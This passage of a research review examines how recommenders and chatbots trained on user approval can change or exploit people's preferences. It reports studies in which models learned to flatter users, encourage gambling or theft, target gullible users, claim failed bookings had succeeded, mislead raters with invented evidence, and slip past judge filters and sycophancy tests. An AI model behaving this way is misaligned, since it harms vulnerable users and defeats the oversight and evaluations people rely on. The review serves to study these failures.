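Scoring a system by users' initial preferences can even lead it to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each further step at −10. The assistant continues to encourage him because it is scored only by his initial ambition. The change in his preferences is a side effect of fulfilling that ambition, and the assistant gains nothing from it.

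In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study lock-in across a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At every step, the assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that best suit current conditions. They are also affected by friends' values and random changes.

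If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and one leaves out friends and random changes, these rules imply that the user's values settle at a fixed distance behind the values that would suit conditions best:

distance = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, α is 0 and the distance is *v* / *w*. If an assistant pulls the user 10 per cent of the way towards its picture at each step but updates that picture by only 2 per cent, α / λ is 5 and the distance is six times as large as it would be without the assistant. If the assistant updated its picture by 50 per cent, the distance would be only a fifth larger than without it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed strength of alignment can keep people from adapting, and that more adaptive assistants could reduce this risk.

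The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, and does not test whether real ones do. It also assumes that conditions favour one set of values at any time. The model's main contribution is showing how lock-in could arise even when nothing rewards it. People consult an assistant with an outdated picture of them, and use it more when it agrees with them. A user and an assistant can therefore remain in close agreement while the values of both stop suiting current conditions.

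### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two above. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob, if he starts with his original views, and for Derek, if he starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at that step | converted, if *H* > 2 | left alone |
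| Final | the person's at the end | converted | encouraged until the last step |
| Initial | the person's at the start | left alone | encouraged |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | left alone | encouraged |
| Constrained real-time | the person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | left alone | left alone |
| Myopic | the person's at that step, with a horizon of one | left alone | encouraged |
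| Privileged | one set that developers consider correct | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | every set the person could come to have | left alone | left alone |

The final reward gives the system the most freedom, since the system can do anything that leaves the person approving afterwards. Carroll and colleagues liken it to training language models on people's approval of finished answers. The natural-shifts objective avoids some lock-in because it lets preferences develop as they would have without the system. But a system that follows it still pushes Derek into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition if the system hadn't been there.

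Only two of the objectives leave both men alone regardless of what developers choose as correct, and both are very cautious. The constrained objective forbids all influence, including influence the person would welcome. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. When the versions disagree as strongly as the two Bobs do, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

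Such caution can have a downside. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would think the trainer should nudge her, or at least be less sure that it should not. Yet Carroll and colleagues give the two Dianas the same scores as the two Bobs, so a rule that uses only the scores must either allow the influence in both cases or prevent it in both.

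Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description could help distinguish the two cases, for example by including whether the influence relies on false claims, but they expect that developers will rarely manage to record everything that matters. They conclude that developers must either judge which kinds of influence are acceptable or settle for systems that do very little. The problem would remain even if developers knew exactly how each person's preferences work, as the model assumes.

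### Shorter and longer horizons

Bob's recommender gains from influence only if training counts rewards over at least three steps, which suggests that a short horizon would be a simple safeguard. A short horizon helps in two ways. A system cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if training never counts more than five. And when influence lowers reward at first, a short horizon may end before the system makes up the loss.

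Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the second point for simple cases where a person can switch from one set of preferences to another but cannot switch back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the change. This is because the system loses reward only once by making the change, but gains from it at every later step.

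However, some influence increases clicks immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the service less and click less later. With a horizon of one step, the recommender always chooses clickbait because it counts only the immediate click. A longer horizon includes the later loss of clicks. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons, with some success. But a longer horizon could also let the recommender gain from habits that take weeks to form, so a company might reduce clickbait and encourage addiction instead.

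Even for a single form of influence, the best policy can change more than once as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence costs 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero:

| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 | do nothing |
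| 6 steps | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 | do nothing |

A developer who tested this system only at 5 and 16 steps would find no incentive to influence users, although the incentive exists at every length in between.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that were supposed to maximise only immediate reward. In a simple test, one action gave less immediate reward but put the learner in a better position at the next step, so a truly short-sighted learner should never choose it. Some learners came to choose it when a second algorithm repeatedly compared several of them and copied the more successful ones. This algorithm in effect lengthened the horizon by selecting learners that benefited from their own earlier actions.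 In a simulated recommender, the same procedure led to larger changes in the users and their interests.

Krueger and colleagues proposed regularly moving the learners between groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has caused. Companies that compare versions of a recommender over several weeks and keep the best one also select for long-run results, even if each version predicts only the next click. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents could likewise acquire hidden incentives to make their users more predictable.

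### Experiments with simulated users

These arguments show when a recommender would gain by changing what users like, but not whether a training algorithm would find that strategy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this question with simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They also wanted to give companies a way to check a recommender before releasing it, because the choice of recommender affects how users' preferences will change.

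Their method has two parts. First, a model learns from records of past interactions how users' choices change with what they see. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model infers them from each user's history, assuming that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes choose at random. It can then predict how a new recommender would shift those preferences. Second, the predicted shifts are compared with shifts that the developers consider safe, such as those that would happen without the new system. Training penalises the recommender when its predicted shifts differ too much from the safe ones.

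In the simulations, recommenders trained for long-run engagement changed users' preferences in ways that made them more predictable. Recommenders trained with the penalty avoided this and still achieved engagement. The method's weakness is that it relies on records of past behaviour, which may be of little use for predicting how people would respond to a recommender unlike any they have used. A warning would be most valuable for that kind of recommender.

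Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User tampering in reinforcement learning recommender systems*, used a causal diagram to show that a recommender could gain by changing its users' opinions. In their simulation of political content recommendation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned this strategy. Its early recommendations polarised the simulated users, and its later ones then succeeded more reliably by catering to the polarised opinions.

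These studies are good evidence that ordinary training can produce recommenders that tamper with users' preferences without being instructed to. They are much weaker evidence about people, because the researchers decided how the simulated users' preferences would respond to content. If real tastes change more slowly, or return to normal after a few days, the same strategy might never make up for the reward it gives up while changing them. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, summarised the 2022 work as revealing that certain recommenders "try to manipulate" users' preferences, beliefs and moods, which goes well beyond what an experiment with only simulated users can show.

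### Recommenders in use

Some of the conditions for preference tampering exist in deployed systems. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites a very large short-video service that used reinforcement learning to make users return more often. This kind of training can reward a recommender for changing users' preferences, even if the benefit takes many sessions to appear. Carroll and colleagues considered it an open question whether any such system had learned to produce harmful long-term changes.

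Clickbait is a poor example of preference tampering, although they consider it consistent with their theory. A misleading headline can exploit curiosity the reader already had. If it does change her, in their own model she comes to distrust the service and clicks less, a side effect that lowers the recommender's later score.

Many studies of real services measure amplification, which is how much more of some content a ranking algorithm shows than a simpler feed would. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking showed more emotional content and more hostility towards political opponents, and users reported that these posts made them feel worse about the other side.

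This is evidence that the ranking affects what people see and how they feel about it, but not that their taste in posts changed. Any system that predicts clicks would show more angry posts to people who have always clicked on them. Feeling worse about opponents is closer to a real change in the user, but a feeling reported just after reading a post may soon pass, and it may not make anyone click more.

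To find out whether a recommender changes preferences or only reveals them, researchers would need to randomly assign users to different recommenders and later have them all choose from the same posts. If the groups chose differently, a recommender would have changed its users' tastes, though the change might be a side effect rather than preference tampering.

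## Language models trained on their users' approval

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing posts, a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so training it on users' ratings can reward flattery, reassurance or lies that suit one person. Developers still have reasons to train this way, because clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are free, paid raters are expensive, and satisfied users tend to come back.

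Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how such training can change a model's behaviour. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model answered a batch of simulated users, and another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

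| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | wants to drink, gamble, steal or the like, and wants support for it | encourage the behaviour and stop mentioning its consequences |
| Booking | wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on actions | is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | leave out the risks, which made the user more likely to do it |
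| Politics | holds a political view | agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began giving harmful replies, which grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a fictional pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicines from her pharmacy to buy tickets, and the trained model called her plan clever. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but the ratings caused the manipulation, so Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make it more effective.

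### Aiming at the users who reward it

In real therapy, many people would rate honest advice above encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded advice against it. The model received notes on each user's character, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

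A made-up example shows why training favours this. Suppose susceptible users give encouragement a 9 and caution a 4, while the others give encouragement a 2 and caution an 8. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

cautious with everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92

encouraging with everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

encouraging only with susceptible users: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

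Targeting produces the highest average score, but only by a tenth of a point, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice it. With these numbers, encouragement raises the expected score when a user's chance of being susceptible is above about 55 per cent.

The model learned to target susceptible users even when it was not told they were gullible. In one version of the experiment, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target those who liked red even faster. In another version, there were no notes and the opening messages revealed little about the users. The model struggled to identify susceptible users after a single message, but managed it over two turns. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, it made more mistakes, and its replies were harmful in 75 per cent of conversations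 with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. Chatbots that remember their users have much more information about them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine leading models and found that personal details made them more emotionally agreeable. Whether the details also made the models' judgements less independent depended on the model's role.

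### Safeguards that missed the change

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in therapy and politics the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as deception. The judge missed much of this even though it could see that the booking had failed and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

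Standard tests also failed to reveal the problem. One sycophancy test adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" to a quiz question and measures whether the model's accuracy changes. Another measures whether a model praises an argument or poem more when the user likes it. On these tests and a test of toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2 per cent of therapy users had been susceptible, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not remove the harmful therapy replies. The tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so a good score was weak evidence of how the model would treat a susceptible user.

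Williams and colleagues also told a model to examine its own motives and write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, although some passages described keeping the user dependent. This is weak evidence of planning, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its reply.

### Fixed preferences, false beliefs and changed preferences

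The experiment could show that training exploits preferences users already have, that it creates false beliefs, or that it changes preferences. The instructions that defined the simulated users help distinguish these possibilities.

In the therapy setting, the instructions for a susceptible overspender specified that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the political setting, they specified that users prefer replies that match their ideology. These instructions stayed the same whatever the chatbot wrote, so during training it learned to exploit preferences that its replies could not change.

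In the booking setting, the user holds a false belief but still wants a ticket, and would presumably lower the rating on learning that there isn't one. The chatbot's instructions also made deception easier because they included a statement that users would never know about an error unless told.

Only the advice setting comes close to changing preferences. In one example, the simulated user starts out unsure whether to gamble. A model estimates from the conversation how likely she is to do it, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether she does. If she gambles, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may then rate the chatbot's next reply more highly. Training used the average rating across the conversation, so it also rewarded the earlier reply that nudged her towards gambling.

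Her experience has changed her ratings, but perhaps not her preferences. The instructions described her as an emotional person who rates replies by how she feels, so a good mood could raise her rating of any reply. If her preferences had changed, she would rank the same replies differently, as the nurse did when she came to like summaries that left out the doctor's doubts. Williams and colleagues did not test whether her rankings changed. They called the behaviour "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" better suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as those in preferences or values.

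The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, since changing a user can become worthwhile over a longer conversation. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments therefore left open whether language models would learn slower kinds of influence.

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' susceptibility, the failed bookings and the pleasant experiences into the experiment, so it can't show how often such things happen. It is much better evidence that ordinary training can lead a model to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, even if there are only a few, provided the model can recognise them. The experiment had no real users, partly because exposing people to such replies could be unethical.

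### Raters who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence on false beliefs from real raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages and ten students to judge computer programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

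For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models. One had learned from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Training | Approval by raters | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
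|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. Afterwards, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so they had not simply become careless.

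The result for programs is less surprising because Wen and colleagues chose a reward that matched the students' weak checks. The result in the first row of the table is more worrying because its reward came from ordinary preference data. The raters might have done better with more time, but real raters are often in a hurry too. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether outputs were correct, the models misled raters far less often.

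The raters wanted correct answers throughout, so their preferences had not changed. Changing their preferences also could not have raised the training score, because the reward models and tests were fixed before these raters judged the trained models' output.

A chatbot can also leave someone with a false belief while giving only true examples. Suppose a hidden rule is "even numbers" and a woman guesses "numbers that go up by two". If a chatbot keeps offering examples such as 4, 6, 8, they all fit the real rule, but she can't learn from them that her guess is too narrow. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 29.5 per cent of people who received random even numbers discovered the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an unmodified GPT model.

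### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from real use began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

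According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. None of OpenAI's tests for approving a release specifically measured sycophancy.

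This is useful evidence that training on approval can cause trouble outside a simulation, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and did not report the effect of the clicks separately. There is also no sign that the update changed what users like. It was in use for less than a week, and the clicks that trained it came from people who had used earlier versions. The simplest explanation is that many of them already liked agreeable replies, although earlier chatbots may have encouraged that taste.

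OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But, as with recommenders, it could also reward a model for slowly changing what satisfies them.

Sycophancy persisted after the update. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

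### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

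People rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality across the three experiments. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it. In the live conversations, it left people about 25 per cent more convinced they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Telling people a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

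Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so knowing that models flatter may not help people recognise flattery in a conversation about their own behaviour.

The comparison may exaggerate how much people like flattery. It had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. But the direction of the effect is clear, and a developer who trained on these ratings would be rewarding endorsement.

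The ratings do not show whether people already liked endorsement or came to like it. In the live experiment, participants rated the chatbot only after eight turns, by which time it had made them more certain that they were right. That certainty may have made agreement look more accurate to them, so part of the higher rating could be a result of the chatbot's influence. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same pair of replies before and after the conversation.

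*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to studying a change in preferences. Participants talked every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. The sycophantic chatbot made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. If that leads someone to prefer the chatbot's company, the chatbot has caused a preference shift that benefits it. This would be preference tampering only if training had favoured sycophancy because it causes this shift, and not just because people immediately like being agreed with.

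*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a trial, registered in May, that should help to distinguish people who like agreement from people who mistakenly believe the agreeable answer is right. Each participant answers 30 multiple-choice questions and sees an AI's answers, which are randomly right or wrong and randomly agree or disagree with the participant's own. Participants rate the AI's answers before and after learning the truth. Someone who gives a wrong but agreeable answer a high rating at first and a low one later was misled, while someone whose rating stays high values agreement for its own sake.

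*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratings can become skewed even when no rater's preferences change. If a model's biased answers are also better written than its others, raters will choose them for their quality, and training will amplify the bias.

### When the evaluator is a model

The standards of model judges can shift too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without earlier text in its context (the material it reads before answering). Some of this text tries to persuade the model, and some is ordinary reading or research. The paper reports that accumulating context changes models' stated beliefs and behaviour, but these are not the same as the standards a judge uses to grade answers.

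When a judge model scores several drafts, its earlier scores often remain in its context and can act as an anchor for the next one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this by giving eight models 20 fixed texts to score, and found that earlier scores influenced later ones. Because the texts stayed the same, writing quality could not explain the change. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses this sensitivity deliberately, by showing the judge one scored example from the same category to make its scale more consistent.

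When several models work together, it is harder to tell whether the answers or the judge's scoring has changed. Other models' opinions may lead one model to revise its answer and the judge to score that answer differently. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) separates the two effects and cites earlier work in which persuasive cues, such as a majority opinion, raised judges' scores for incorrect solutions to mathematical problems.

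These shifts may be easier to undo than a change in a person's tastes. If the judge's internal settings have not changed, clearing its context restores its earlier standards. A lasting shift would require retraining. But even a temporary shift could matter during training. If a judge scores many answers without its context being cleared, early answers can affect the scores of later ones, so the system being trained might gain by changing the judge's standards. None of these four studies trained a system to see whether it would learn to do this.

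## Experiments on people whose preferences moved after talking to a chatbot

Simulated users have whatever preferences their instructions give them, so only experiments on people can show whether talking to a chatbot changes what someone wants. Four studies from 2026 measured people's choices, values or beliefs before and after such a conversation, and in one of them the choice was whether to talk to an AI again.

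### Choosing an AI again

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a survey and two experiments with 1,951 participants in total, followed by a 28-day study with OpenAI. They preregistered all of these, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. The 250 survey participants had no conversation, so the evidence on short conversations comes from the two experiments.

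In two experiments, each participant recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people got the kind they had not chosen. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

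Afterwards, participants chose a partner for their next emotional experience. People who had just talked to an AI had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing an AI. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human (*p* < 0.001).

| Assigned partner | People | Chose an AI before | Chose an AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

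Shi and colleagues conclude that interacting with an AI made people more willing to choose it again. But the "before" column, calculated from their published group sizes, shows that the AI group's preferences hardly changed. Most of the gap between the groups arose because people who had talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again. The comparison over time is rough, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and no group went without a conversation. Still, the experiments are better evidence that people come to favour whichever partner they have just tried than that AI is especially appealing.

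The participants may also have wanted the same thing throughout and changed only their beliefs about who could provide it. Those who talked to an AI rated it as more supportive (*d* = 0.91) and less judgemental (*d* = 0.50) than they had expected. Those who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than expected (*d* = 1.02). Someone who wants a kind listener would choose differently after learning that an AI or a stranger can be one.

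### A month of daily conversations

The 28-day study is closer to ordinary use. Shi and colleagues analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to prompts about personal matters, prompts about other matters, or free choice of topic. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one answer.

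Across all groups, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent (*d* = 0.12), and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (*d* = −0.12). These are small effects, but they differed a great deal between topics:

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
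| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The paper's table only partly supports the abstract's claim that preferences shifted "only when conversations turned personal". The move away from humans was statistically clear only in the personal group, but interest in talking to an AI rose almost as much among people who chose their own topics. An automatic classifier labelled 9.6 per cent of their conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1 per cent in the personal group, so perhaps a few personal conversations are enough to raise that interest.

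The non-personal group is a useful baseline because its members used the same chatbot just as regularly. Their preferences barely changed, so familiarity with the chatbot cannot explain the shift in the other groups. However, fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis. The groups also differed at the start, when 31.6 per cent of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a difference this large only about four times in a thousand, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

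Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found that the personal group had about three times the odds of choosing an AI at the end (95 per cent interval 2.1 to 4.4). This makes a real shift likely, though the adjustment can't remove other differences between the groups. The researchers also recorded only whom people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to.

Of the four studies, this one comes closest to showing a system changing people's preferences about itself. A company that keeps the versions of a chatbot that people return to would benefit from such a shift. The odds of choosing an AI afterwards about doubled with each standard deviation increase in how much the conversations validated a person's feelings. But people who bring more problems to a chatbot also receive more validation, so the validation may not have caused the shift.

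### A shift that faded within the session

Shi and colleagues' listeners were instructed to be warm, but Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot shifts people's values even when it is instructed to stay neutral. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from online posts. In one, a person must decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city even though their partner likes where they live now. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated from 1 to 6 how well short descriptions of people with different values matched them.

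Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other 50 people instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues calculated how much weight each person gave to values that serve their own interests, such as achievement and independence, compared with values that concern other people and social order. Compared with the readers, people who chatted moved towards values that serve their own interests by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Most of this change came from higher ratings for achievement and power, and concern for others hardly fell.

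After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences between the chat groups and the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A typical session took 29 minutes, so the shift disappeared within minutes. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from the chat groups moving back, and the rest came from the readers slowly drifting in the direction the chat groups had first moved.

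The design is strong because Rahman and colleagues assigned people at random, measured their values beforehand and used different questions each time. But those who chatted spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma, while the readers spent nine, so some of the shift may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer.

The shift was an unintended side effect that did not benefit the models. People who rated their chatbot more highly did not detectably shift more. With 150 people, the study could have missed a modest link, but there is no sign that training on these ratings would have rewarded the shift.

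Rahman and colleagues think the conversation temporarily made some values more prominent without changing a person's long-term ranking of them. Even a brief change could matter for an evaluator, because raters usually score an answer right after reading it.

### Moral judgements pushed towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects of the studies in this section, but it is also the smallest study. It recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight once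 more.

For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario under secret instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, the control, a different chatbot talked about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

| Ratings | First | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
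|---|---|---|---|
| Started below 5, chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Started above 5, chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversations (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion seem to have worked and lasted, while the control ratings stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues argue that the chatbot caused the changes because ratings moved in both directions, often in the same people. They also found that participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and infer that nobody noticed the persuasion. That inference is weak, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still find it pleasant.

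### Regression to the mean

Even without persuasion, high ratings would tend to fall and low ratings to rise because of regression to the mean, which also explained most apparent trends in ecology. A person's first rating depends partly on chance, through their mood or how they happen to picture the scene at the time.

Suppose ratings average 5.5 on both occasions, with the same spread, and the correlation between a rating and the same person's rating two weeks later is 0.8. The expected second rating is then:

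second rating = 5.5 + 0.8 × (first rating − 5.5)

Someone whose first rating is 8 has an expected second rating of 7.5, and someone whose first rating is 3 has an expected second rating of 3.5. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot would have argued for leniency with the first person and strictness with the second, so it would appear to have persuaded both.

A control group reveals this regression to the mean only if it is split in the same way. Suppose half of a control group's ratings start at 8 and half at 3, and two weeks later they average 7.5 and 3.5. The overall average is 5.5 both times, although each half has moved by half a point. The control row in the table pools high and low ratings like this, so its stability doesn't rule out regression. Teng and colleagues' overall "persuasion index" has a similar weakness. In the persuasion conversations, any movement in the chatbot's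 direction counts as positive, so regression raises the index for high and low ratings alike. In the control conversations, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so the two tend to cancel.

Teng and colleagues check for regression in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Immediately after the conversations, the persuaded ratings had changed more than control ratings from the same side of the scale, both for leniency (*p* = 0.045) and for strictness (*p* = 0.008). The immediate shift therefore passes this check, though only barely for leniency. The control ratings hardly moved in those five minutes, probably because people remembered the number they had just given.

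The check is much less convincing for the two-week result. A test of whether the persuasion lasted would compare the change from the first rating to the last in the persuaded ratings and in controls from the same side. Teng and colleagues instead compared the second rating with the last. Between these two, the persuaded ratings stayed level, while control ratings that had begun above 5 fell (*p* = 0.005). In the supplement, Teng and colleagues attribute this fall to regression, yet they treat the difference between the groups (*p* = 0.033) as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

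The gap between the control and persuaded ratings was closing because the control ratings were falling towards the level that the persuaded ratings had already reached. Some of the leniency at two weeks would therefore have appeared without the chatbot. The low control ratings also rose somewhat, and over the same period they did not differ significantly from the ratings that the chatbot had raised (*p* = 0.12). No test compared the first rating with the last, so it is unclear how much of the effect remained.

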